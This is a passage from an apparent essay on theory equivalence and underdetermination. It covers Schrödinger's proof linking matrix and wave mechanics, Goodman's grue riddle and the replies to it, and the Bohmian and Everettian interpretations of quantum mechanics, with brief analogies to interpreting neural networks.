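In matrix mechanics, the law of motion for the spring becomes d²Q/dt² = −ω²Q. The entry Qⱼₖ oscillates at the angular frequency ωⱼₖ = (Eⱼ − Eₖ)/ħ, so differentiating it twice multiplies it by −ωⱼₖ². The law therefore requires that

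(ω² − ωⱼₖ²)Qⱼₖ = 0

An entry of Q can be nonzero only if the two energies differ by exactly ħω. The energy levels are equally spaced, and Q has nonzero entries only between neighbouring levels. The levels have a minimum because the energy is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

The quantum condition fixes the size of the entries. Momentum is mass times the rate of change of position, so Pⱼₖ = imωⱼₖQⱼₖ. Substituting this into the diagonal entry of QP − PQ for rung n gives

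|Qₙ,ₙ₊₁|² − |Qₙ,ₙ₋₁|² = ħ/2mω

No state lies below n = 0, so for that state the second term vanishes and Q₀₁ = √(ħ/2mω). The terms P²/2m and mω²Q²/2 each contribute mω²Q₀₁²/2, or ħω/4, to the lowest energy, which is therefore ħω/2. The higher energies are 3ħω/2, 5ħω/2, and so on.

In wave mechanics, V(x) is mω²x²/2. Write a for the length √(ħ/mω). One can check by differentiating that the two lowest solutions are

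ψ₀(x) = (1/√(a√π)) e^(−x²/2a²), with energy ħω/2

ψ₁(x) = (√2 x/a) ψ₀(x), with energy 3ħω/2

The first is a single hump. The second has a hump to the right of the centre and a dip to the left. The energies are the same as before, and Perovic (2008), in *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, quotes Schrödinger's own remark that his levels were "exactly those of Heisenberg's theory". To get the matrix element, one multiplies the two functions together with x between them and integrates over all positions:

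∫ψ₀ x ψ₁ dx = (√2/a) ∫x²ψ₀² dx = (√2/a)(a²/2) = a/√2 = √(ħ/2mω)

This is Q₀₁ again. For an electron vibrating at the frequency of orange light, it is about 0.14 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a hydrogen atom.

### How Schrödinger found the connection

Other physicists noticed the agreement before anyone could explain it. According to *Schrödinger's Wave Mechanics* (2026), Arnold Sommerfeld wrote to Schrödinger on 3 February 1926 that his results were "completely consistent" with those of the matrix theory. Schrödinger first looked for an abstract mathematical reason and failed to find one. In *Quantum mechanics, radiation, and the equivalence proof* (2024), Blum and Jähnert cite a one-page attempt in his notebooks that breaks off with the words "I cannot do anything with this". He discussed the question with the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who could not find the connection either.

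Schrödinger found the connection while working on radiation. Wave mechanics gave the frequencies of spectral lines but had no rule for their brightness. In February he was calculating how an electric field splits the lines of hydrogen, a problem that did not involve brightness. This required integrals of two wave functions with a coordinate between them, like the one above, and most of them came out as zero. The nonzero integrals matched the selection rules, which spectroscopists already used to determine which transitions produce light. Schrödinger guessed that the integral gave the brightness of a line. Since brightness in matrix mechanics depends on Qⱼₖ, he tried equating Qⱼₖ with the integral. After several failed attempts he found a matching expression for P, and on 11 March he told Max Planck that he had made the connection two days earlier.

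The notes are mostly undated, so Blum and Jähnert partly inferred their order. But that May, Schrödinger wrote to a colleague that the selection rules had been his "first hint" for deciphering the matrix elements. He got from one theory to the other through the light from atoms, which both had to predict, and did not need to settle what was in the atom.

The argument he published is more general. It uses operators, which are instructions for changing one function into another. The operator for position is "multiply by x", and the operator for momentum is "differentiate and multiply by −iħ". One also needs a set of wave functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … that are at right angles to each other, in the sense that the product of any two integrates to zero, and that can be added together in suitable amounts to make any other wave function. Madrid Casado (2008), in *A brief history of the mathematical equivalence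 between the two quantum mechanics*, gives the rule that turns an operator F into a matrix:

Fⱼₖ = ∫φⱼ* (Fφₖ) dx

(The star means that i becomes −i wherever it occurs.) Under this rule, sums of operators become sums of matrices, and products become products. For any function ψ, the two operators satisfy

x(−iħ dψ/dx) − (−iħ) d(xψ)/dx = iħψ

so the matrices satisfy QP − PQ = iħ1, whichever set of functions one starts from. If the set consists of the solutions of the wave equation for a particular atom, H also comes out diagonal, with the atom's energies along the diagonal, and Q and P obey the equations of motion of matrix mechanics. Solving Schrödinger's equation and making H diagonal are then the same task.

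Physicists in Göttingen had good reason to welcome the rule. Pauli had worked out hydrogen's energies with matrices, but his method did not give the brightness of its spectral lines. The rule let them use wave functions to calculate the entries of Q one at a time. Heisenberg called this the greatest result of Schrödinger's theory, in the same letter in which he called its physics disgusting.

Muller (1997) points out in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics* that wave mechanics had no operators for position and momentum until Schrödinger needed them for the proof. The formula for brightness was also new, and Schrödinger got its final form by comparing his integral with the matrix theory. Like Lorentz, he was partly adjusting his theory to match its rival while arguing that the two agreed.

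### The way back from matrices to waves

A full equivalence also requires recovering the waves from the matrices. Schrödinger held that at most one operator can belong to a given matrix, but admitted in a footnote that he had not proved that there always is one. Madrid Casado explains why there might not be. If a matrix comes from such an operator, the squares of the entries in each row and column add up to a finite total, and the original postulates of matrix mechanics did not require this.

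The other gap concerns the wave functions. Suppose someone has an atom's matrices but not its wave functions. They can multiply Q by itself to get Q², Q³ and all higher powers. If φⱼ is real, the jth diagonal entry of Qⁿ should equal ∫xⁿφⱼ² dx. These integrals are called the moments of φⱼ², and under some conditions a complete list of moments determines a function. Schrödinger wrote that the conditions were very general, but did not state them.

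Muller looked for the theorem Schrödinger might have had in mind. The only candidate requires the wave functions to be real and positive for them to be recovered this way. But ψ₁ is negative to the left of the centre, so the argument fails even for Schrödinger's own oscillator. Muller at first thought later mathematics could repair this part of the proof, but he withdrew the repair in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics (Addendum)* (1999). Some of hydrogen's wave functions, for example, have a kink at the nucleus, and the integrals are no longer well defined for high enough powers of momentum. Relaxing the conditions to allow kinks does not help with every possible force. Even the modern versions of the two theories are therefore not equivalent in exactly the sense Schrödinger intended, though they are equivalent in another sense.

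### Was the equivalence of 1926 a myth?

Muller argues that no one could have proved the two theories equivalent in March 1926, because they were not yet equivalent. Matrix mechanics had no state space (the set of all states a system can be in), and nothing in it corresponded to a wave function or a region of space. Someone using wave mechanics could say that a detector had found an electron in a certain region, but someone using matrix mechanics could not. As late as February 1927, Heisenberg asked Pauli how one could assign probabilities to positions if positions themselves were undefined.

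Wave mechanics was also incomplete at first. Matrix mechanics included an equation for how quantities change over time, but Schrödinger did not find the corresponding equation for waves until June 1926.

An experiment could also have tested Schrödinger's cloud. In the lowest state of the oscillator, half of the cloud lies on each side of the centre, so a detector covering only the right-hand side should register a charge of e/2. Matrix mechanics gave no reason to expect any charge other than e. Experimenters had only ever found whole multiples of e, which was already evidence against the cloud.

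The agreement that Schrödinger set out to explain was limited. Muller counts four frequencies in the spectrum of hydrogen, a rule about angular momentum, and the energies of a few simple systems such as the oscillator. Bohr's model, as Sommerfeld had extended it, still accounted for more of the evidence than either new theory.

The missing state space seems the most serious of these points because it was deliberate. Heisenberg regarded getting rid of unobservable states as an achievement. The charge experiment is weaker evidence of what physicists should have noticed before the proof, because Schrödinger's charge cloud came out of the proof itself. According to Blum and Jähnert, he arrived at it once he saw that he could read the matrix elements as the strengths of an oscillating electric charge.

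Perovic replies that Muller judges the proof by a goal Schrödinger did not have. On this reading, Schrödinger wanted to show that the theories agreed within a limited domain, the stationary states of Bohr's atom. Wave mechanics had already reproduced Bohr's energies, and he wanted to know whether matrix mechanics fitted the same picture. For this purpose, constructing matrices from waves was enough. Schrödinger devotes the main part of his paper to that construction. He calls the reverse construction, of waves from matrices, a "supplement" and only sketches it. Perovic also doubts that anyone in 1926 believed the theories agreed about everything observable, since physicists were still debating what recent X-ray scattering experiments implied for the two theories.

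This explains the layout of the paper better than Muller's reading does, but it is harder to reconcile with Schrödinger's statements that the theories were "completely equivalent from the mathematical point of view" and that the equivalence "also exists conversely". Perovic calls the narrower claim an "ontological" equivalence, which is misleading because the two sides agreed about the energies of the stationary states but not about whether anything in the atom was vibrating in space. In the same paper, Schrödinger argued that wave mechanics was the better physical theory because one could picture what it described and combine it with Maxwell's equations.

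### How the two became one theory

Both theories changed over the next six years. In the summer of 1926 Born used wave mechanics to study collisions between particles, which matrix mechanics could not handle. He and Pauli came to treat |ψ|² as the probability of finding an electron at a given place, and physicists stopped treating the electron as a cloud of charge. Paul Dirac, in Cambridge, introduced states into matrix mechanics. A state was an infinite list of numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, and a matrix became a rule for turning one list into another.

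The mathematician John von Neumann brought these changes together in work that he completed in 1932. To connect the states he used a theorem of Frigyes Riesz and Ernst Fischer. Once one has chosen a set φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, every wave function corresponds to exactly one list, and every list whose squares have a finite total corresponds to a wave function:

cₖ = ∫φₖ*ψ dx and ψ = c₀φ₀ + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …

Under the correspondence, ∫|ψ|² dx also equals |c₀|² + |c₁|² + |c₂|² + …, so if the probabilities add up to 1 in one version, they do in the other.

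For example, the oscillator can be in the state (ψ₀ + ψ₁)/√2. The corresponding list is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0, …). To find the probability that the particle is to the right of the centre, someone using waves integrates the square of the wave function over the right-hand side and gets 0.90. Someone using matrices needs a matrix R for the question "is it on the right?". Its entries are

R₀₀ = R₁₁ = 1/2 and R₀₁ = R₁₀ = ∫ψ₀ψ₁ dx from 0 to ∞ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

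and applying it to the list gives (1/2)(R₀₀ + R₁₁ + 2R₀₁), which is also 0.90. Here the entries of R come from the wave functions, but von Neumann's theory of operators provides such a matrix for any region from Q itself. Nobody could have done this in March 1926. For Schrödinger, the same 0.90 would have been the share of the electron's charge on the right-hand side, whereas for Born it was the chance of finding the whole electron there.

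Heisenberg described this change as keeping Schrödinger's formalism and replacing his interpretation. Muller objects that the charge density had been part of the mathematics of wave mechanics, and that physicists replaced it with probabilities. But for a single electron, the formulas for charge density and probability density differ only by the factor e, so the change was more in what the formula described than in the mathematics.

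Muller notes that a statement about the value of ψ at a single point still cannot be translated into a statement about matrices. That value is surplus structure, because changing a wave function at one point does not affect any of the integrals.

This case supports the argument from precedent less than one might expect. In March 1926 the two sides had different ontologies, but their theories did not make all the same predictions. By 1932 the theories matched in their predictions and in everything else that mattered, and what exists according to the combined theory became a separate dispute.

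The case of matrix and wave mechanics is a better precedent for rival theories that turn out to be translatable. A linear, invertible rule connects the lists of numbers with the wave functions, even though an infinite table and a wave in space have nothing in common as variables. The theorem about neural networks with equal predictive distributions guarantees a rule of the same kind. But physicists obtained a complete translation only after dropping the parts that would not translate, including Schrödinger's cloud of charge and Heisenberg's ban on states. They could do this because they were still building the theories. A researcher who compares a trained network with human concepts cannot simply discard the parts of the network that have no translation, since its predictions may depend on them.

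## 1946 to 1983: Goodman's grue and the choice of predicates

Lorentz and Einstein described the evidence in the same words but disagreed about what explained it. In the 1940s Nelson Goodman noticed that the words used to describe evidence can change what it seems to support.

Goodman was arguing against Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and other philosophers who wanted a theory of confirmation as exact as logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* says that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it supports it. These philosophers hoped to calculate the strength of that support from only the form of the sentences stating the evidence and the hypothesis.

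Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, answered with an example about a bowl of marbles. Someone has drawn one marble a day for ninety-nine days, up to and including VE day in May 1945, and every marble was red. Anyone would expect the next one to be red. Goodman then calls a marble S if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are therefore also S. If only the form of the evidence matters, it supports "the next marble is S" exactly as well as "the next marble is red", but these predictions contradict each other, because a marble drawn after VE day is S only if it isn't red.

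Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support the expectation that it will hold for unobserved cases too. "Red" is projectible and "S" is not, but he knew of no general rule for telling the two kinds apart. The problem doesn't depend on the date in the definition of S, since he also gave a version in which S means "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100".

Becker (1977), in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, argued that any data will "confirm" any prediction unless a theory of confirmation includes some test of which generalisations are lawlike. Goodman had only illustrated this. For example, we could call a marble T if it was drawn by VE day and is red, or if it was not drawn by then and is made of cheese. The ninety-nine marbles drawn by VE day are all red and therefore all T, so they would "confirm" that the next marble drawn is made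 of cheese.

### A hundred emeralds

Goodman's best-known version comes from his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It defines two predicates using some future time t. Something is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Something is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t.

People often get this definition wrong. For example, Langridge, in *What Does the Underdetermination Argument Show?*, defines grue as being green up to the current time and blue afterwards, so that a grue emerald would have to change colour. Goodman's definition doesn't require anything to change colour. A green stone that someone examined yesterday is grue, and can stay green and grue for ever. If all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody will dig up before t are blue already. Goodman complained about the misunderstanding in the 1970s,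 though he thought that much the same riddle arises if one applies the word to momentary stages of a thing.

Suppose people have examined 100 emeralds before t and found them all green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit these observations. But if nobody examines the next emerald until after t, the first hypothesis predicts that it will be green and the second predicts that it will be blue.

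Looking at that stone will decide between them. Grue differs in this way from the ether, because no observation could separate Einstein's theory from Lorentz's in its final form. If the stone is green, the grue hypothesis is false, but anyone can then define a new grue with a later t that fits all 101 stones, just as infinitely many curves still pass through an enlarged set of measurements. Two predictors can therefore have equally perfect records so far even though one uses a predicate that would count as artificial in the other's vocabulary. Researchers have looked for features of this kind in trained neural networks.

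### Why the mention of time does not settle it

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition, unlike that of "green", mentions a time. Carnap made a similar objection in his 1947 reply to Goodman. He wanted to restrict the theory of confirmation to purely qualitative predicates, which refer to no particular time, place or object.

Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our colours as follows:

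green: examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen

blue: examined before t and bleen, or not examined before t and grue

For this speaker, "green" is the word that mentions a time. A little arithmetic makes the symmetry plain. Let c be +1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one, let e be +1 if someone examines the stone before t and −1 if nobody does, and let g be +1 for grue and −1 for bleen. Goodman's definitions amount to

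g = c × e

and since e × e is always 1, multiplying both sides by e gives

c = g × e

The two equations have the same form, so nothing in the definitions makes c more basic than g. Anyone who knows when people examined the stones can use the equations to translate perfectly between the two languages. The speakers still make opposite predictions about the next emerald. Similarly, the two networks that stored a planet's position in different coordinates disagreed about a new case.

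The one real asymmetry is that people can sort green stones from blue ones without knowing the date, but would need to know it to sort grue from bleen. This asymmetry depends on human eyes. A creature whose sensations tracked grue and bleen would need to know the date to pick out the green stones. We expect our eyes to keep responding to green after t, but everything that has produced that response so far has also been grue, so this expectation is another case of preferring green.

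### Habit and natural selection

Goodman's solution was to compare how often people had used each predicate in past predictions. They had used "green" in many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and "grue" in none. He called a predicate with a long record of such use entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict about new cases, his rule is to reject the one whose predicates are much less entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things that a word picks out, so a foreign word for green is as entrenched as the English one. A new scientific term can also inherit some entrenchment from related older terms, since otherwise the rule would forbid scientists to introduce new predicates.

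This rule gives the right answer about emeralds, but only by describing which predicates we use. People who had always spoken of grue and bleen would follow the same rule and expect a blue stone. Goodman accepted this because he thought that justifying induction meant finding the rules that good inductive practice follows, and that the entrenched predicates had become the right ones by becoming entrenched. His rule may well settle arguments among people who share a history of predictions, but it gives no reason to expect that a learner without that history would prefer green.

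Quine tried to explain where the habit comes from. In "Natural Kinds" (1969, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Natural kind*), he argued that a standard of similarity must in some sense be innate. An animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some "prior spacing of qualities", Quine thought, it could never acquire a habit, because every stimulus would be as similar to the circle as every other. He added that natural selection presumably produced this sense of similarity, in so far as it fits the regularities of nature (reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). In his view, science later replaces it with a better standard, under which two things are more alike the more easily one could take the other's place in the "cosmic machine revealed by science".

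If so, green is projectible because green things form a kind, or at least come closer to forming one than grue things do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind as a grouping that does not depend on humans, and gives the chemical elements as the usual example.

Quine's account explains why humans share a standard of similarity before they have language, and why that standard has served them well. But it cannot explain why they are right to prefer green to grue when t is still in the future. An ancestor who thought grue leaves were edible would have eaten the same leaves as one who thought green leaves were edible, and would have left as many children. Natural selection could remove only creatures that used a grue-like concept whose t had already passed. To conclude that our standard will keep working, we have to project its past success. Quine was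 content to do so because he did not think philosophers could judge science from outside it.

Another difficulty with the appeal to science is that scientists change their minds about what counts as a kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chemists regarded "phlogisticated air" as a kind until Lavoisier's revolution. Quine himself remarked that colour matters a great deal to our innate sense of similarity but hardly at all to physics.

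### Natural properties

David Lewis thought the difference between green and grue lay in the things themselves. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counted every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or nothing like each other, therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so merely sharing a property cannot make them alike. Lewis concluded that any adequate theory must pick out a small minority of properties as natural. Sharing these properties makes things resemble each other, and they bear on what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, with unit electric charge at the top and being metallic some way down. Lewis doubted that colours were perfectly natural, but he ranked blue well above grue.

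If "green" does pick out a more natural property than "grue", natural properties would explain why human predicates are right. Green things would be alike in a way that grue things are not, and people who relied on that likeness would be following more than habit. Lewis's theory gives a condition for our predicates to be right but doesn't show that they meet it. Green is usually considered more natural because it fits so well with everything else people have discovered, but they discovered all of it before t, so Goodman's problem applies to those discoveries too.

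Goodman spoke only of relevant kinds, and held that a kind can be relevant for one purpose but not for another. Hacking (2007) defends this view in *Natural Kinds*, but adds that Goodman may have overstated it, since he could seem to imply that there is never any point in calling some kinds natural. Biologists, for example, can classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history. Facts about nature bear on both classifications, but which one matters depends on what a biologist wants to know.

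Philosophers also use natural properties to answer Max Newman's objection to structural realism. Lewis himself was less concerned with justifying induction than with what makes a thought a thought about green. Suppose an interpreter tries to work out what someone believes and wants from what she perceives and does. Two possible worlds might be the same in everything she will ever perceive or do, but differ in the colour of some emeralds she never comes across. If the interpreter swaps these worlds, giving each the probability and desirability the other had, the new account of her mind will fit her behaviour exactly as well as the old one.

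No further observation of her could decide between the interpretations, so the underdetermination is permanent, like that of Newton's absolute velocity. Lewis's remedy was a principle of charity. Among the interpretations that fit, the correct one attributes the more natural contents to her, so she counts as inclined to believe that things are green rather than grue. She could still believe that things are grue, but she would have to do or think something that the ordinary interpretation fits badly.

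Lewis held that naturalness is part of what gives a thought one content rather than another. He insisted that this was not a psychological discovery that people's thoughts happen to concern natural properties. He may be right about the meaning of thoughts, but the principle is then of limited use for studying an unfamiliar learner. Anyone who applies it will find familiar concepts in the learner's mind partly because the principle favours them, and it does not predict what colour the learner will expect the next emerald to be.

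### Would the stone have been green if nobody had looked?

In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that every predicate is projectible and that the trouble comes from how people get their samples. Someone may have seen only red lobsters because all the ones she saw had been cooked. She should not conclude that all lobsters are red, since she knows that those lobsters would not have been red if they had not been cooked. Jackson applied the same test to examining emeralds. A green emerald that someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because a green emerald that nobody examines before t is bleen.

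Jackson's condition agrees well with ordinary statistics, where the first question about a sample is whether the way it was collected affected the result. But it needs some repair to handle another of Goodman's inventions, the emerose, which is either an emerald that someone examines before t or a rose that nobody examines before t. Every examined emerose is green, and would still have been green if nobody had examined it, yet nobody should conclude that the unexamined roses are green. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition to require that the objects would also still have belonged to the group if nobody had examined them. This excludes the emerose, because an emerald that nobody had examined would not have been one. Goodman's variant with marble 100 is harder to exclude. It mentions neither time nor examination, and the first ninety-nine marbles would still have been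 red, and still not marble 100, if they had stayed in the bowl.

A more basic objection is that someone who projects grue can reason in the same way. He will hold that an examined emerald would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and therefore would have been blue. Warren (2021) discusses this objection in *Gruesome Counterfactuals* and notes that some of Jackson's successors can accept the symmetry. Alfred Schramm, for instance, tried to show only that the evidence confirms at most one of the two hypotheses.

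Whether Jackson explains why our predicates are right depends on how we read his condition. If it is about what people believe about unexamined stones, it fits green-speakers and grue-speakers equally well. If it is about the stones themselves, green-speakers are right as long as digging up an emerald and looking at it does not affect its colour. Nearly everyone believes that it doesn't, and surely that is reasonable, but this belief rests on the same sort of experience as the belief that the next emerald will be green.

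### Priors and simplicity

A Bayesian, who represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's theorem, can say exactly how much the 100 emeralds contribute. Writing E for the evidence,

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(all green) / P(all grue)] × [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)]

Both hypotheses imply that emeralds examined before t will be green, so the last ratio is 1. Someone who thought the green hypothesis a thousand times as likely as the grue one before seeing any emeralds still thinks so after seeing a hundred. Her preference comes entirely from her prior, the probabilities she started with.

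Starting with no preference doesn't solve her problem either. If she treats every proportion of green emeralds as equally likely, the formula for the coin of unknown bias, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives a probability of 101/102 that the next stone is green. If she does the same with grue emeralds, it gives the same probability that the next stone is grue, which after t means blue.

As an answer to Goodman, then, the Bayesian account states our preference for green precisely without explaining why it is right. It does put a limit on how long a grue-like expectation can last. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/2 to all emeralds being green. She divides the other half among hypotheses in which the first k stones that people examine are green and the rest blue, with 1/4 for k = 1, 1/8 for k = 2, and so on. After n green stones, only the hypotheses with k equal to n or more survive, and their original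 probabilities add up to 1/2ⁿ. The probability that all emeralds are green has become

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2ⁿ)

which is 512/513 after ten stones. However she divides that half among the values of k, this probability will approach 1 if the stones go on being green, because infinitely many rivals cannot all have a large share. But it may take any length of time. If she puts the whole half on k = 1,000, she will think the thousand-and-first stone as likely to be blue as green.

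A prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight, which many people would choose, does not by itself favour green, because one has to measure simplicity in some language. In ours, "all emeralds are green" is short, and the grue hypothesis needs a clause about t. In the language of grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is short, and the green hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue if someone examines them before t, and otherwise bleen". To prefer our way of measuring, one needs a reason to prefer our predicates, and finding that reason was the original problem.

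Even within one language, the simplest description can be the wrong one to project. Goodman's 1946 paper ends with an example, which he owed to Hempel, of a machine that tosses up a ball every minute, with every third ball red. After ninety-six tosses, anyone would confidently expect two balls that are not red and then a red one. If one describes the evidence toss by toss, as a third of the balls being red, the Hempel-Oppenheim theory of confirmation gives this prediction a degree of only 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If one describes it as thirty-two groups of three, each with two balls that are not red followed by a red one, the degree is 1. The more complicated predicate is clearly better here. But if one treated all ninety-six tosses as a single object, the theory would give a degree of 1 to an exact repetition of the whole series, even if the colours had come in no order at all.

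In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov found a way to make simplicity depend less on language. They measured a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. For every hypothesis, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most the same fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. But a program that translates between green and grue only has to check whether someone examined a stone before t, and that same check accounts for the whole difference in length between the green and grue hypotheses. Switching languages can therefore reverse which hypothesis is simpler, so the limit on the change does not settle the choice between them.

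## 1952 to 2025: the interpretations of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics as formulated by 1932 has two rules for how a wave function changes. Between measurements, it follows Schrödinger's equation. During a measurement, it collapses at random into a state with one definite result, and |ψ|² gives the probability of each result (the Born rule). The theory does not define what counts as a measurement.

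Measuring devices consist of atoms, so Schrödinger's equation should apply to them too. Suppose a device measures an electron's spin, a property that always comes out as either up or down along whichever direction one chooses. An electron that is definitely up makes the device read "up", and one that is definitely down makes it read "down". But electrons can also be in a superposition, a sum of the two states with weights a and b. Schrödinger's equation is linear, which means that the sum of two solutions is also a solution, so the device joins the sum:

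a(up, device ready) + b(down, device ready) → a(up, device reads "up") + b(down, device reads "down")

Nobody has ever seen a device in such a state. Egg and Saatsi (2021), in *Scientific realism and underdetermination in quantum theory*, follow the philosopher Tim Maudlin in presenting this measurement problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The wave function specifies all of a system's physical properties.
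2. The wave function always changes according to a linear equation, such as Schrödinger's.
3. Measurements have definite outcomes.

David Bohm denied the first claim in 1952 by adding particles to the wave function. Hugh Everett denied the third in 1957, holding that every outcome occurs. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) denied the second by changing Schrödinger's equation. Other physicists deny that the wave function describes a physical system at all.

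### Bohm's particles and their guiding wave

Bohm revived an idea that de Broglie had proposed in 1927. Particles exist, each has an exact position at every moment, and the wave function is a second real thing that steers them. At each point a wave function has a size R and a phase θ, so one can write ψ = Re^(iθ). In one dimension, a particle of mass m at position x has the velocity

v = (ħ/m) ∂θ/∂x

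This is the guidance equation. With several particles, θ depends on all their positions, so each particle's velocity depends on where the others are at that instant, however far away they are. This is why Bell, who admired Bohm's theory, was willing to consider a preferred frame like Lorentz's.

Bohm's theory matches the standard predictions because of how a crowd of such particles moves. Substituting Re^(iθ) into Schrödinger's equation gives, among other things,

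∂(R²)/∂t = −∂(R²v)/∂x

Now imagine many repetitions of an experiment, with the particle starting in a different place each time, and let ρ be the density of these starting places. The density in a short stretch of the line changes only because particles flow in and out of it, so

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂x

R² and ρ obey the same equation, so if they are equal at one moment they stay equal. R² is |ψ|², the Born rule's probability for position. Bohm's followers assume that the positions start with this distribution. We read the result of every experiment from the position of something, such as a pointer or ink on a page, so the theory then gives the standard probabilities for every result.

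The same reasoning shows that other guidance equations would also work. Callender (2020), in *Can We Quarantine the Quantum Blight?*, notes that in three dimensions one can add any circulating flow that leaves the density unchanged everywhere. The particles' paths would change, possibly wildly, but no observation would reveal the change. Callender expects ordinary scientific considerations, such as symmetry, to narrow the choice of equation.

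### A particle at rest in a box

Consider an electron confined between two walls a distance L apart, in its state of lowest energy. If x is the distance from the centre, the wave function is

ψ = √(2/L) cos(πx/L) e^(−iEt/ħ), with E = π²ħ²/2mL²

The phase, −Et/ħ, is the same everywhere in the box. Its slope is therefore zero, and so is the velocity of Bohm's electron. Yet a physicist who measures the electron's momentum will typically find a value of about πħ/L in one direction or the other. In a box one nanometre wide, that corresponds to a speed of about 364 kilometres per second.

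One way to measure the momentum is to remove the walls suddenly, wait for a long time t, see where the electron is, and multiply the distance it has covered by m/t. Schrödinger's equation implies that the results will have the standard distribution for momentum:

P(p) = (4πL/ħ) cos²(pL/2ħ) / (π² − p²L²/ħ²)²

Bohm's theory predicts the same distribution of results because it gives the same distribution of positions at every moment. When the walls are removed, the wave spreads out, its phase begins to vary from place to place, and the electron starts to move. Two possible paths can never cross, since the velocity depends only on the place and the time, so the proportion of possible electrons to the right of any given one stays constant. For an electron that starts a quarter of a nanometre to the right of the centre, this proportion is 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 9%. According to the formula, 9%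 of the results are above 4.02ħ/L, so the measurement gives this electron, which had no momentum in the box, a final speed of about 465 kilometres per second to the right.

Einstein used an example of this kind against Bohm in 1953. A momentum measurement cannot refute Bohm's account, though the example makes it hard to believe at first, because the two descriptions disagree only about what the electron was doing before the measurement disturbed it.

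### The tunnelling experiment of 2025

In July 2025 Violetta Sharoglazova, Jan Klaers and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on a closely related case and presented it as a challenge to Bohm's theory. They studied tunnelling, in which a quantum particle enters a region where its total energy E is less than its potential energy V. A classical particle would turn back at the edge, but the wave function continues into the region and dies away as e^(−κx), where κ = √(2m(V − E))/ħ. A wave function of this form again has the same phase everywhere, so Bohm's particle is at rest.

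The experimenters sent photons along a channel with a second channel beside it. Photons leak between the channels at a known rate, so the proportion that had leaked served as a clock. From this they inferred a nonzero speed inside the barrier, which increased as the photons' energy fell. In *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, their 2025 defence of the result, they maintain that the inferred speed agrees with the guidance equation where the wave travels freely but disagrees with it where the wave dies away.

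Several physicists objected within months. *Apparent energy-speed relationship poses no challenge to Bohmian mechanics* (2025) includes a simulation of a pulse passing into the barrier and tunnelling between the channels. Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025) also rejected the challenge, in a comment that *Nature* published in 2026. *Is Bohmian mechanics missing some motion?* (2025) calls the experiment inconclusive. Another reply states the central objection in its title, *The measured speed in the evanescent regime reflects the spatial decay of the wavefunction, not particle motion* (2025). The quantity ħκ/m has the units of a speed and increases as the energy falls, but it measures how steeply the wave function decays.

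The critics seem right that the experiment does not contradict a prediction of Bohm's theory. The experimenters recorded where the photons were, and Bohm's theory predicts the same distribution of positions as standard quantum mechanics. Any disagreement must come from inferring a speed from those positions, and Bohm's followers can reject that inference. The experiment does clearly show how little Bohm's velocities have to do with what a physicist would naturally call a measurement of speed. The debate has continued in papers such as *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (2026).

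### Everett's branches

Everett kept Schrödinger's equation and dropped collapse. In his theory only the wave function exists, and after the spin measurement both parts of the sum are real. One contains a device that reads "up" and a physicist who sees "up", and the other contains a device that reads "down" and a physicist who sees "down".

Decoherence prevents the two physicists from noticing each other. The device scatters light and air molecules, which carry away records of its reading. Soon the two parts of the wave function differ in the states of so many particles that they can no longer interfere with each other in practice, and each develops as if the other did not exist. Everettians call these parts branches, or worlds.

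The main difficulty for Everett's theory is probability. If |a|² is 2/3, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of 2/3, but in Everett's theory both results are certain to occur. Everettians have argued that a rational person who expected to branch should bet as if the Born rule gave the chances. Critics doubt that this explains why experimenters see the frequencies they do.

Bohm's theory contains the same wave function as Everett's, and therefore the same branches. The particles are in one branch, and the others continue to evolve without them. Everettians have argued that the particles are redundant, because even a branch without particles has all the structure of a physicist reading a result. Bohm's followers answer that pointers and physicists consist of particles, and that a wave function alone contains no definite results. So people who disagree about how to solve the measurement problem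 will also disagree about whether the particles are surplus structure. Absolute velocity was a simpler case, because nobody needed it to explain why experiments have results.

For systems of slow particles, Bohm's and Everett's theories are a better example of empirical equivalence than Lorentz's and Einstein's. Their predictions agree because of Bohm's guidance equation, so Bohm did not need to borrow results from Everett. Translation works only from Everett's theory to Bohm's, because Everett's has no way to express where a Bohmian particle is. But both theories include the wave function, which fixes all the probabilities.

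### Spontaneous collapse

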